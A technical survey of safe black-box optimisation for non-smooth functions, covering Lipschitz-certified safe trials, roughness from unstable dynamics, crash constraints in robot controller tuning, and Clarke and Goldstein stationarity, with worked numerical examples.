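# Safe black-box optimisation for non-smooth objectives

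## Optimising an unknown function when every trial must be safe

Black-box optimisation is the search for good inputs to a function that can be measured but has no known formula. An engineer tries an input, measures a noisy value and then picks another input. In the safe version, some inputs cause damage, and the engineer must avoid them in every trial without knowing beforehand which they are. Such problems arise in manufacturing, in adjusting medical treatments and especially in policy search, where the inputs are the parameters of a controller or decision rule and each trial involves running it.

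In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) tuned the steering controller of an Opel Astra this way. The controller had three adjustable parameters, and each trial was one lap of a closed test track, at about 55 km/h on the straights. They scored each lap by how far the car strayed from its planned path in position and heading. The car had to stay within 2 m of the path, and its yaw rate (how fast it turns about its vertical axis) had to stay within 0.2 radians per second after a simulated sideways disturbance of 1 m. The yaw limit was needed because some settings follow the bends closely but oscillate on the straight, so an unsafe lap can still score well. In 15 laps with one parameter free, the score improved by 70% over the starting controller. A second run of 13 laps with all three free gained another 28% or so over its own starting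 point, and no lap in either run broke a limit.

### The problem and its terms

In general form, the task is to

minimise f(x) subject to c_i(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m,

where x is a list of d parameters, f is the objective and the c_i are the constraints. For the car, c_1(x) is the largest deviation on the lap minus 2 m. The constraint margin is the distance left to the limit, −c_i(x), so a lap that peaks at 1.5 m has a margin of 0.5 m. (Many papers maximise f and flip the sign of the constraints, which changes nothing of substance.)

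This problem is distinctive because the optimiser knows so little. *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) assumes that the objective and all the constraints are unknown, and that the optimiser can observe only noisy values of them at feasible points. If the constraints were known, the engineer could exclude unsafe inputs before starting, as *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) notes. Knowing the physical limits is not enough to do this, because an engineer who knows where the edge of the track is still does not know which parameters will send the car over it.

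A trial here is any point at which someone measures the functions. Trials include the iterates, which are the successive solutions that an algorithm keeps and updates, and also the points around the current iterate that many algorithms measure to estimate a slope. Those extra points must be safe too, because a car can hit the barrier even on a lap driven only to estimate a slope.

Papers differ on which value must respect the limit. Berkenkamp, Menn and Usmanova, each with colleagues, impose it on the underlying function c_i(x). *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) imposes it on the noisy value that each trial produces. If the noise is sensor error, the underlying value is the one that matters. If the noise is a gust of wind, the gust actually moves the car, so the car may still break the limit despite a guarantee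 about the underlying function, unless the engineer has left room for gusts in the limit.

The guarantees in this field rely on a few definitions, including Lipschitz continuity. A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of points x and y, so L limits how fast the value can change. With L = 10, the values at two settings 0.05 apart differ by at most 0.5.

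Smoothness similarly limits how fast the gradient can change. A function is M-smooth if its gradient exists everywhere and ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ M‖x − y‖. The function x² has gradient 2x, so M = 2. The function |x| has L = 1, but no finite M works. Its slope changes by 2 between −0.001 and 0.001, a distance of 0.002, which requires M to be at least 1,000, and closer pairs of points on either side of zero require larger values. The car's constraints can also be non-smooth. The largest deviation on a lap is a maximum over time, and its curve can kink where a change of parameters moves the worst moment from one bend of the track to another.

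Noise ξ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ; formally, the expectation of exp(λξ) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ. With σ = 0.1, a reading exceeds the true value by 0.3 or more at most about 1.1% of the time. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, list radar and LiDAR readings and network delays among the cases where noise is not sub-Gaussian. Menn and colleagues make the stronger but simpler assumption that the size of the noise has a hard bound E, and in return their guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

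It also matters whether the optimiser can measure two points under the same noise. With two-point feedback it can, and additive noise then cancels when one measurement is subtracted from the other. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019), a survey, describes this as being able to recall a single noise realisation. A simulator with a fixed random seed allows it. With one-point feedback, every measurement has fresh noise, as every lap of a real track does. Suppose someone estimates a slope from two points 0.01 apart, using one-point feedback and noise with standard deviation 0.1. The error in the difference is about 0.14, and dividing by 0.01 turns it into an error of about 14 in the slope.

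The cost shows up in the number of measurements. For convex Lipschitz functions measured with noise, Ye and Chang (2025), in *Can a One-Point Feedback Zeroth-order Algorithm Achieve Linear Dimension Dependent Sample Complexity?*, list bounds that grow like d/ε² with two-point feedback and d²/ε⁴ with one-point feedback, where ε is the target accuracy. For ten parameters and ε = 0.1 that is 1,000 against 1,000,000, leaving out constants and taking the noise variance as 1. (They use "one-point" for one measurement per step. Usmanova and her colleagues take differences of two measurements and still call the setting one-point, because the noise is fresh each time. The noise is what matters for safety on hardware, so the term has that meaning here.)

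The last definition, the KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point, describes a solution. It is a feasible point where non-negative multiples of the gradients of the active constraints, those with no margin left, balance the objective's gradient. For example, when minimising f(x) = x² subject to 1 − x ≤ 0, the objective's gradient at x = 1 is 2 and the constraint's is −1, so a multiplier λ = 2 balances them. Algorithms stop at approximate KKT points, where the gradients nearly balance and the product of each multiplier and its constraint's margin is small. At x = 1.1, λ = 2.2 balances the gradients exactly, and its product with the margin of 0.1 is 0.22. These definitions require gradients, but a kinked function has none at its kinks, where its minimum often lies.

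### Three meanings of "satisfying the constraints"

Papers on constrained optimisation use similar names for rather different guarantees. The weakest guarantee covers only the final solution. Constrained Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial using a probabilistic model fitted to the earlier ones, requires the final solution to be feasible, but Stenger and colleagues stress that it explicitly allows violations along the way. The car could leave the track any number of times during the search, provided the final controller kept it on. This standard is sensible in simulation. Chance constraints, which require the solution to respect a limit with probability at least 1 − δ, also do not prevent violations during the search.

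Another kind of guarantee covers the run as a whole. Research on online convex optimisation, which studies repeated decisions under changing convex losses, has often bounded the sum of c(x_t) over all rounds. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, point out that strictly feasible rounds can cancel violations in this sum. Nine laps at 1.7 m and one at 4 m give 9 × (−0.3) + 2 = −0.7, which passes, although the car was 2 m beyond its limit on one lap. Their own measure sums only the squared violations, so nothing cancels, and it gives 4 for the same ten laps. A bound on this measure still allows violations, as long as they do not accumulate too fast.

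From here on, safety means that every trial satisfies every constraint, either always or with a stated high probability. That probability has to cover the whole run rather than each trial separately. If each of 100 trials independently had a 1% risk of violating a constraint, the chance of at least one violation would be about 63%.

Requiring every trial to be safe is demanding and not always appropriate. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reserve this standard for cases where any violation would be very harmful, such as injuring a patient or wrecking a robot. Where a crash only spoils one experiment, they recommend methods that accept a few crashes, since bolder exploration may find a better policy. *VABO* (2021) lets users set a budget for the total cost of violations. A budget of zero comes close to the safe setting, and an infinite budget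 gives ordinary constrained optimisation.

### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

No algorithm can guarantee this kind of safety from data alone, because there are no measurements before the first trial. Whatever point the engineer picks, some possible constraint function would make it unsafe. The engineer therefore needs a starting point x_0 already known to be feasible. Berkenkamp and colleagues remark that in robotics a safe but poorly performing start is often available from a simulation or from domain knowledge, and the car study began from a deliberately conservative setting.

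Suppose the first lap shows a margin of exactly 0.5 m. This measurement alone does not guarantee that any other point is safe to try, because the constraint function could equal −0.5 at x_0 and +1 everywhere else. Assuming that the constraint is continuous does not help much. Continuity guarantees that some neighbourhood of x_0 is safe but does not give its size, which an engineer needs to choose a safe second trial.

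A Lipschitz constant supplies the number. If c has constant L, then for any x

c(x) ≤ c(x_0) + L‖x − x_0‖,

and the right-hand side is at most zero whenever ‖x − x_0‖ ≤ −c(x_0)/L. A margin of 0.5 and L = 10 therefore certify a ball of radius 0.5/10 = 0.05 around x_0. Every point in that ball is safe, whatever the function does elsewhere and however many kinks it has, since the argument never mentions a gradient.

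Noise shrinks the ball, because the true margin may be smaller than the measured one. If a reading can be off by at most E, the radius becomes (measured margin − E)/L. In the simulations for the car study, Menn and colleagues rescaled each parameter to run from 0 to 1 and used E = 0.1 and L = 10 for the deviation from the path. A measured peak of 1.5 m then certifies a radius of (0.5 − 0.1)/10, or 0.04. With several constraints, the smallest radius applies. For the yaw rate they used E = 0.1 and L = 3, so a lap with a measured peak of 0.05 radians per second certifies a radius of only (0.15 − 0.1)/3, or about 0.017, and a lap with a measured peak above 0.1 certifies no new parameter settings.

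The engineer can enlarge the certified region by trying a point inside the ball, measuring the margin there and drawing a new ball around it. Menn and colleagues prove by induction that every trial is safe, because the start is safe by assumption and each new point lies within the certified radius of an earlier safe point. If the constraint rises at the full rate L in some direction, the safety limit is 0.05 away in that direction and no sequence of trials will pass it. Usually the constraint rises more slowly, so the margins at new points are larger than in the worst case and the balls reach further.

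Even so, the balls are small. A ball of radius 0.05 covers a tenth of the range with one parameter, but about 0.05% of the volume with three.

Three consequences follow, and they recur in almost every method. First, the start must be strictly feasible, because a margin of zero gives a radius of zero. Second, the search may miss the global optimum, because no chain of certified steps can cross a band of unsafe settings to reach a better region beyond it. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore aim only for the best point safely reachable from the start. Third, the guarantee holds only if L is at least the true constant. If the true constant is 20 and the engineer uses 10, the "safe" ball of radius 0.05 may contain points where c = +0.5. Overstating L keeps the search safe but slows it, since L = 100 would cut the radius to 0.005.

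Fiedler and colleagues argue that estimating L from the trials is circular under a hard safety requirement, because those trials would already have to be safe. Engineers therefore have to get L from elsewhere, such as a simulation. Other assumptions can replace L, such as a smoothness constant or a bound on the function's complexity, but guaranteeing safety is impossible without any assumptions on the constraints, as Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) note in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. *SMGO-Δ* (2022) handles Lipschitz constraints without knowing their constants or needing a feasible start. It finds a feasible point after finitely many trials, but every trial before that may violate the constraints.

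### Why methods for known constraints do not carry over

Projected gradient descent and the Frank-Wolfe method are long-standing ways to keep iterates feasible. Projected gradient descent takes a step and, if the step leaves the feasible set, moves to the nearest point inside it. Frank-Wolfe minimises a linear approximation of the objective over the feasible set and moves towards the minimiser. Both need a description of the set in advance, because they solve a small optimisation problem over the whole set at every step. If the feasible inputs are the interval from 0 to 1 and a step lands on 1.3, projection returns 1, but this requires knowing where the interval ends, and finding that out by experiment would mean trying points on both sides of the end.

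Linear constraints are a partial exception. A modest number of measurements near a safe starting point can give an approximation of the feasible polytope, and researchers have built safe variants of Frank-Wolfe on that basis. This approach does not carry over to curved or kinked constraints. *Zeroth-Order Constrained Optimization from a Control Perspective via Feedback Linearization* (2025) describes non-convex problems with black-box constraints as largely unexplored, since most methods that work from function values still require constraint gradients or convexity.

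Recent theory suggests that not knowing the constraints adds more to the number of queries needed than the constraints themselves or the non-smoothness of the objective. *Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints* (2026) proves that, for non-convex problems with noise, optimising a non-smooth function over a closed convex set takes no more queries, in order of magnitude, than optimising a smooth one without constraints. Those algorithms are given the set, and the bounds are much worse when it is unknown. For smooth convex problems, Usmanova and colleagues (2022) estimated that safety multiplies the number of queries by about 1/ε³, which is 1,000 at ε = 0.1. Some of that increase may come from their method of analysis, as they knew of no lower bound for safe optimisation under unknown constraints.

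Two approaches remain for non-smooth problems. The first smooths the functions by averaging them over small balls, which yields usable gradients, and adds a log barrier, a term that grows without bound as the safety margin shrinks and so pushes the iterates back from the limit. The second fits a surrogate model, typically a Gaussian process, to the measurements so far and tries only points that can be shown to be safe under the model's assumptions. The barrier approach finds only a local solution, and the number of measurements it needs grows polynomially with the number of parameters. The surrogate approach can search the whole reachable region, but for most common models the number of measurements may grow exponentially.

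## Identifying the kind of non-smoothness

A function can be non-smooth in three ways, which differ in what an engineer can still guarantee. A function with kinks has a finite Lipschitz constant but no gradient at some points. A rough function is continuous, but the slope between two nearby points can be arbitrarily steep, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. A function with jumps is discontinuous. One robot controller can produce all three, for example a kinked tracking error, a rough long-run cost and a jump where the robot falls over.

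### Why a smoothness-based step fails at a kink

Methods for smooth functions usually choose their steps with a quadratic bound. If c is M-smooth, then for any step s from x

c(x + s) ≤ c(x) + ∇c(x)·s + (M/2)‖s‖².

For example, the constraint c(x) = max(0, x) − 0.05 is flat to the left of zero and has slope 1 to the right. At x = −0.01 the gradient is zero and the margin is 0.05. By the bound with M = 10, a step of 0.1 to the right should raise c by at most 5 × 0.1² = 0.05, which would just use up the margin. The true rise is 0.09, so the trial breaks the limit by 0.04.

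The Lipschitz bound with L = 1 allows for a rise of 0.1 over the same step, which covers the true rise. It therefore certifies a step of only 0.05, which ends at x = 0.04 with a margin of 0.01.

Increasing M shrinks the region near the kink where the quadratic bound fails, but no fixed M eliminates it. From x = −a, the bound fails for some step whenever M is below 1/(2a). At a = 0.01, any M of 50 or more is enough, so an engineer who had chosen M = 100 would see no violation. From x = −0.001, the same M fails, because a step of 0.01 raises c by 0.009 and the bound allows only 0.005.

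The quadratic bound fails at kinks where the slope suddenly increases, as it does when a function is the maximum of several others. The minimum of several M-smooth functions also has kinks, but the slope drops there, and the bound still holds with the gradient of whichever function is smallest at x. Safety constraints tend to have the first kind of kink because they usually concern the worst moment of a run, which is a maximum over time.

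Both bounds fail at a jump. Suppose c = −0.05 for x ≤ 0 and c = 1 for x > 0. At x = −0.01, the Lipschitz bound with L = 1 certifies a step of 0.05, and the quadratic bound with M = 10 certifies a step of 0.1. Either step, taken to the right, lands where c = 1. Larger constants shorten the steps, but the shorter steps still cross the jump from points close enough to it.

### Where kinks come from

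Maxima are the most common source of non-smoothness. In an experiment by Usmanova and colleagues, a simulated vehicle had to steer round a circular obstacle, with one constraint per time step requiring it to be outside the circle. Each constraint is a smooth function of the controller's parameters if the dynamics are smooth. Their algorithm replaces the constraints with their maximum, which has kinks for the same reason as the car's largest deviation. These kinks are partly a matter of choice, because a single run gives the values at every time step. An engineer can instead keep the constraints separate and apply a quadratic bound to each, but must then handle hundreds of them.

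H∞ control, a form of robust control, minimises the largest factor by which the system amplifies a disturbance of any frequency. Because this objective is a maximum over frequencies, it has a kink where the most amplified frequency changes.

Absolute errors are another source of kinks. In the tutorial example of Stenger and colleagues, a cart balances a pole for 30 seconds, and the cost averages the absolute values of a weighted tracking error and of the control input over all time steps. Each absolute value has a kink where its argument crosses zero. With N time steps, each term has a weight of only 1/N, so the cost has many faint kinks and can look smooth at the scale of a typical optimisation step. A maximum over time has fewer kinks, but averaging does not shrink them.

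Saturation also produces kinks. A motor delivers the commanded torque up to some limit, beyond which the torque stays constant. A Lipschitz bound still holds after a function is clipped once in this way, since clipping never makes the function steeper.

### Objectives and constraints need separate treatment

A non-smooth objective can prevent convergence. For example, gradient descent on |x| with a fixed step of 0.05, started at 0.03, alternates forever between 0.03 and −0.02. The slope has size 1 right up to the minimum, so it doesn't indicate that the minimum is near. This wastes trials but is safe as long as the constraints still limit every step correctly.

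Kinks in the objective need not prevent convergence either. A Lipschitz function has a gradient at almost every point, so a randomly chosen point almost surely has one. For H∞ control with dynamic controllers, Soleymani and Jaillet (2026) proved in *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search* that, under certain conditions, the cost of a controller that is stationary to within ε exceeds the optimum by at most a constant multiple of ε.

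A non-smooth constraint threatens safety because the engineer uses a bound on it to decide which points to try, and if the bound is wrong, the next trial may cause damage. The engineer should therefore classify the objective and each constraint separately. If the objective has kinks but the constraints are smooth, quadratic bounds can still keep the trials safe, and only the search for a better objective value needs a non-smooth method. A constraint with kinks needs a Lipschitz bound even if the objective is smooth.

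### Roughness from unstable dynamics

For rough functions, Hölder continuity replaces Lipschitz continuity. A function is Hölder continuous with exponent α, where 0 < α ≤ 1, if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C‖x − y‖^α for some constant C. The Lipschitz condition is the case α = 1. For example, a ball dropped from height h hits the floor at speed √(2gh), which has α = 1/2 near h = 0. A drop of 1 mm gives a speed of 0.14 m/s, and a drop from a hundredth of that height gives a tenth of that speed.

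If the engineer knew C and α, they could still use a margin to certify a ball of radius (margin/C)^(1/α). With a margin of 0.5, C = 10 and α = 1/2, the radius is 0.0025, compared with 0.05 in the Lipschitz case. With three parameters, the ball has 1/8,000 of the volume of the Lipschitz ball.

A function can also lack a finite L because its slope grows without limit far from zero, as the slope of x² does. *Revisiting Randomized Smoothing* (2025) develops gradient-free methods for such functions. This case is more harmless than roughness because restricting x to a bounded range gives x² a finite L. The same restriction does not help with a rough function, whose slopes are unbounded within arbitrarily small regions.

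Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, explain how control problems become rough even when every component is Lipschitz. They consider a deterministic controller with parameters θ, run for ever, with total cost

J(θ) = Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t),

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, c here is the cost of one step, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later costs count for less. The dynamics have a maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, which means that two runs that start a small distance δ apart separate roughly like δe^(λt). A positive λ is typical of chaos, though a merely unstable equilibrium also has one.

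The separation grows by a factor e^λ per step while the weight on the cost shrinks by a factor γ. If λ < −log γ, the weights shrink faster, the sum of the differences converges, and the cost is Lipschitz. If λ > −log γ, the gap keeps growing until it is as wide as the whole state space, after about T = log(1/δ)/λ steps. From then on the two runs have nothing to do with each other, and the costs still to come carry a weight of γ^T, which equals δ^(−log γ/λ). The cost is therefore Hölder continuous with exponent

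α = −log γ / λ.

In one example, the state lies between −1 and 1, the controller multiplies it by a fixed gain at each step, clipping at both ends, and the cost at each step is the size of the state. With a gain of 1.1, λ is about 0.095. A run that starts at exactly zero stays there and has zero cost. With γ = 0.99, a run that starts at 0.001 has a total cost of about 54 out of a possible 100, and one that starts at 0.000001 has a total cost of about 26, so making the disturbance a thousand times smaller only roughly halves its effect. The exponent is about 0.11. With γ = 0.9, a run that starts at 0.001 has a total cost of less than 0.06, because −log γ is about 0.105, which exceeds λ. Adding a small constant to the controller's output causes the same growth, so the cost is just as sensitive to that parameter.

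The theorem guarantees that J is at least as smooth as the exponent α implies, and the clipping example shows that no better guarantee is possible in general. The theorem does not prove that every system with λ > −log γ is rough. Wang and colleagues note that a constant cost gives a smooth J whatever the dynamics. The clipping example is rough only around a single starting state, and the evidence for roughness almost everywhere, which the word "fractal" suggests, comes from Wang and colleagues' experiments.

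They also point out that J is smooth if the run has a finite length and the dynamics are differentiable. Every real trial ends, but the constants can be so large that a finite L is useless in practice. In the clipping example, an initial offset grows by a factor of 1.1^100, or about 13,800, over 100 steps. If the state must stay below 0.5, the margin at zero certifies offsets only up to about 0.00004.

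Constraints can be less smooth than objectives, because a limit on the worst moment of a run does not discount late differences. If the clipped system runs forever, any offset, however small, eventually takes the state to 1, so the constraint jumps from satisfied to violated. This happens even with γ = 0.9, where the objective is Lipschitz. Lowering γ may make an objective Lipschitz, though it also changes what the objective measures, but it does not remove the jump in such a constraint.

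### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on three simulated tasks with small neural-network controllers. In each, they estimated a gradient at a random parameter vector, moved along it in tiny steps and recorded J, approximating the infinite sum by its first 1,000 terms. For an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, the curve was nearly straight. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, the curve became rougher as γ rose and looked completely non-differentiable at γ = 0.99, a very common setting. For the hopper, a one-legged robot, it was almost straight at γ = 0.8, visibly rough at 0.9 and had no apparent gradient at 0.99. The steps were 10⁻³ for the hopper and 10⁻⁷ for the other two tasks.

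They also devised a numerical test, which draws parameter vectors from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ around a chosen point and computes the variance of J across them, for several values of σ. If J is Lipschitz near the point, the variance shrinks at least as fast as σ², so a plot of log variance against log σ has a slope of at least about 2. If J is only Hölder continuous with exponent α, the variance can shrink as slowly as σ^(2α), which gives a slope of 2α. At γ = 0.9 the pendulum's slope was 1.980. The acrobot's estimated exponent was 0.43, and the hopper's slope was far below 2.

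A slope near 2 does not show that J is differentiable, although Wang and colleagues take it as confirmation. Around zero, |x| has a variance of about 0.36σ², so its slope is also exactly 2. The test can separate rough functions from Lipschitz ones, but not kinks from smooth curves. At a jump, the samples fall on both sides however small σ is, so the variance stops shrinking and the slope is 0.

Other tasks have similarly rough landscapes, including several in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator (*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, 2025). A landscape can also be steep without chaos. In *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) studied a two-dimensional model of a quadrotor that flips over unless its two propellers push equally. The dynamics are not chaotic, yet the objective has a narrow spike at the best policy.

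### Testing for roughness with safe trials only

On hardware, each sample in such a test is a trial and needs to be safe. A normal distribution is unbounded, so some of its samples may fall outside any region certified as safe. One remedy is to sample uniformly from balls of different radii, all inside such a region, so that every trial is safe. The variance then depends on the radius in the same way as it did on σ.

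Certifying a region as safe already requires a bound such as the Lipschitz constant L, so if the constraint is rough, testing for roughness there may cause the accident the test was meant to prevent. Safe trials can show that L is too small if the constraint values measured at two points differ, after allowing for noise, by more than L times the distance between the points. They cannot show that L is large enough, because the constraint may be steepest just outside the region.

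Noise also makes the test harder in practice, because it adds the same variance at every radius. This flattens the slope and can make a smooth function look as if it has a jump. The engineer can estimate the noise variance by repeating one safe trial and then subtract it, but at small radii the function's own contribution is small compared with the noise. If L = 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the samples lie about 0.001 from the centre, the function contributes a variance of at most about 0.0001, against 0.01 from the noise. Measuring the total variance to within 0.0001 takes around 20,000 trials, whereas the car study in the previous section made 28 laps in all. The test is therefore best run in a simulator, and its result applies to the hardware only as far as the simulator reproduces the relevant instabilities and contacts.

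Even in a simulator, a sample can miss a sharp step. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a steep S-shaped curve. Almost every sampled gradient is close to zero, so the gradients appear to vary little, but the rare sample on the steep part would have an enormous gradient. The paper's check compares the spread of the gradients with the spread of the function values. If the values vary much more than the gradients can explain, the algorithm uses only the function values.

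The check needs a simulator that supplies derivatives, so it cannot be used on a true black box. In tests on standard robotics tasks, controlling the variance of the gradient estimates was enough to get strong results without detecting jumps. This is reassuring about convergence in those tasks, but a jump that rarely affects an average can still wreck a robot in one trial.

### Jumps and crashes

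Jumps arise where a small change in parameters changes the course of events. Lowering a robot's foot by a millimetre, for example, can make it trip on a kerb it would otherwise have cleared. Onoda and colleagues name contact and friction as typical causes. Discrete decisions, such as whether to switch a machine on, also cause jumps. Alvo, Russo and Kanoria deal with these by using a simulator's derivatives only where the problem is smooth (*Policy Optimization in Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Action Spaces via Mixed Gradients*, 2026). The way a run is scored can also create jumps. Many training programs end an episode as soon as a simulated humanoid falls, which adds discontinuities to the objective (*Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, 2022).

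When the constraint may jump anywhere, no measurement can certify that a new point is safe. Much of the work on jumps therefore no longer requires every trial to be safe. It covers crash constraints, where a failed trial returns no value, only the fact that it failed. Stenger and colleagues give the example of an unstable controller that forces the operator to stop the experiment.

A common remedy is to give every crashed trial a fixed, poor score. This creates a jump in the objective at the border between crashes and successes, and Stenger and colleagues warn that Gaussian process models work badly unless the function is smooth there. Choosing a penalty that keeps it smooth takes expert knowledge. Other methods train a classifier to predict crashes, or fill in the missing values with pessimistic predictions from the model itself.

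*Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) combines both kinds of information in a single Gaussian process for the constraint. A successful trial supplies a measured value. A crash shows only that the value was above some threshold, which the model also estimates from the data. On three test functions with 2, 6 and 10 parameters, between 69% and 79% of this method's trials were safe, compared with 50% to 70% for three ways of penalising crashes. It also found better solutions. SafeOpt, which tries only points its model classes as safe, had no unsafe trials on the two-parameter function, but it never left the safe region where it started and scaled too poorly to run on the other two functions.

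The newest work, *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026), makes crashes easier to report. In its method, CrashPBO, a person watches two experiments, chooses the better one and flags any crash. The algorithm then ranks each crashed setting below every successful one. This cut crashes by 63% on synthetic functions, and the method also worked on a quadcopter doing backflips, a pendulum swing-up and a balancing unicycle robot. CrashPBO offers no safety guarantee, and its definition of a crash excludes irrecoverable damage.

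The most useful lesson for the strict standard of safety comes from the jumping quadruped on which Marco and colleagues tested their method. High jumps draw a large current, and if it is too large, the voltage drops, the motors shut down and the robot crashes. The outcome of a jump changes abruptly at that point, but the current can change gradually as it approaches it. The researchers used the summed peak current of the eight motors as the constraint and tuned four controller gains over 50 trials. The best jump reached 0.78 m, compared with 0.65 m from earlier manual tuning, and drew about 104 A, below the model's estimated crash threshold of about 112 A.

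Measuring a warning quantity in this way can turn a jump into an ordinary limit on a continuous function, and a Lipschitz bound may apply to that function. However, the quadruped's model learned the threshold partly from crashes. An engineer who must avoid all crashes has to know the threshold before the first trial. Marco and colleagues suggest that analysing the manufacturer's motor limits could give an approximate value.

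## Deciding what counts as a solution

For smooth functions, a point usually counts as a solution if the gradient there has length at most some small ε. With ε = 0.1, every point within 0.05 of the minimum of x² passes this test. For |x|, no point passes, because the slope has size 1 everywhere except at the minimum, where the gradient does not exist.

The standard remedy is the Clarke subdifferential, which replaces the gradient with a set of vectors. At a point x, the set contains every limit of gradients taken at points converging to x, and all weighted averages of those limits. For |x| at zero, the nearby gradients are −1 and 1, so the set is the interval from −1 to 1. At any other point, it contains only the derivative of |x|. A point is Clarke stationary if its set contains zero, and ε-stationary if its set contains a vector of length at most ε.

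The minimum of |x| passes this test, but so does the maximum of −|x|, where the set is also the interval from −1 to 1. The maximum of a smooth function also passes the gradient test, but the function is nearly flat around that point, whereas −|x| falls at a rate of 1 in both directions from its maximum. Every local minimum of a Lipschitz function is Clarke stationary, but a function can also decrease steeply from a Clarke stationary point.

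The test is also hard to pass. For any ε below 1, the only ε-stationary point of |x| is zero, so an algorithm has to reach zero exactly.

### What no algorithm can find

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity of Finding Stationary Points of Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functions*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee finding an ε-stationary point of every Lipschitz function in finite time. For any algorithm and any finite number of queries, there is a Lipschitz function on which the algorithm has at most an even chance of finding one. This holds even if each query returns the exact value and slope, which is more than a black-box optimiser gets.

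One dimension is enough for the proof. Suppose the algorithm queries the points 0 and 1 and receives a value of 0 and a slope of 1 at each. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 fits these answers if it has low points at −0.1 and 0.9 and a high point at 0.4. So does one with low points at −0.2 and 0.8 and a high point at 0.3. The algorithm behaves identically on both functions, but they have no stationary point in common, so its chance of returning a stationary point is at most one half for at least one of them. The same argument works for more queries, with finer zigzags.

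In this example every low point is close to a query, which suggests an easier goal: getting near an ε-stationary point. Kornowski and Shamir (2021), in *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, showed that the number of queries this takes can grow exponentially with the number of parameters d. They start with a function shaped like a steep valley and place its lowest point where the algorithm is unlikely to go. From near that point they cut a narrow channel in a random direction, leading down to a flat region that contains all the ε-stationary points. Queries outside the channel and the flat region reveal nothing about the channel's direction. In high dimensions these regions take up a vanishing share of the space, so the algorithm almost certainly misses them.

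In their proof, for ε below about 0.18 and a controller with d parameters, all T queries stay at least 4/15 away from every ε-stationary point with probability at least 1 − 2T·exp(−d/36). For three parameters this bound is negative, so it rules out nothing. With 28 trials, as in the car study, it is positive only above about 145 parameters. A grid search also gets close to a stationary point when there are few parameters, but a grid with ten values per parameter has 1,000 points for three parameters and 10 billion for ten. The result therefore matters most for large neural-network controllers. The construction uses only linear functions, distances and maxima, so the result doesn't depend on exotic functions.

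### Goldstein stationarity

Zhang and colleagues proposed an achievable target, based on an idea that Goldstein published in 1977. A point x is Goldstein (r, ε)-stationary if some weighted average of subgradients, taken at points within distance r of x, has length at most ε. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1.

For |x| with r = 0.1, the point x = 0.05 passes. The points within 0.1 of it run from −0.05 to 0.15, where the function has slopes of both −1 and 1, and weighting these equally gives an average of zero. The point x = 0.2 fails for any ε below 1, because every slope between 0.1 and 0.3 is 1. The test therefore accepts exactly the points within 0.1 of the minimum, so an algorithm no longer has to find the minimum exactly.

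As r shrinks to zero, the Goldstein test becomes the Clarke test. Zhang and colleagues show that it also implies the ordinary gradient test when the function is M-smooth. If a point is Goldstein stationary with radius ε/(3M) and tolerance ε/3, its gradient has length at most ε. For x², where M = 2, a point that passes the Goldstein test with r = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.1 has a gradient of length at most 0.3.

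Their algorithm shows why the target is achievable. It keeps an average m of gradients sampled within distance r of the current iterate, and tries a step of length r in the direction opposite m. If the objective falls by more than r‖m‖/4, the algorithm takes the step. Otherwise it samples a gradient at a random point along the attempted step and mixes it into m. Because the objective barely fell along that step, the new gradient has on average only a small component along m, or points against it, so mixing it in tends to shorten m. Once m has length at most ε, the iterate must be Goldstein stationary.

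On |x| with r = 0.1, the algorithm starts from the iterate 0.05 with m = 1 and tries a step to −0.05. The function value there is still 0.05, so the algorithm samples a slope between the two points. The slope is −1 half the time, and averaging it with 1 can give a result close to zero.

Each accepted step lowers the objective by at least rε/4. If the starting value exceeds the infimum by at most Δ, the method can accept at most 4Δ/(rε) steps, which is 400 for Δ = 1 and r = ε = 0.1.

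### What the Goldstein test fails to promise

The maximum of −|x| passes the Goldstein test too. More surprisingly, a point can pass although no point near it has a small gradient. Kornowski and Shamir give the example

f(u, v) = (2r + u)·sin(πv/(2r)).

The gradient has length π at the origin. It is (1, 0) at (0, r) and (−1, 0) at (0, −r). These two gradients average to zero, so the origin is Goldstein stationary even with ε = 0. Yet every gradient within distance r of the origin has length at least 1. With r = 0.1, moving from the origin to (0, −0.1) lowers f from 0 to −0.2.

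Fine ripples can make the test give misleading results over much longer distances. Suppose the slope of a function of one variable alternates between 3 and −1 every 0.01. The function rises by 1 per unit of distance overall, so moving left from x = 10 to x = 0 lowers it by 10. But with r = 0.1, every point passes the test, because a weight of 1/4 on the slope of 3 and 3/4 on the slope of −1 gives zero.

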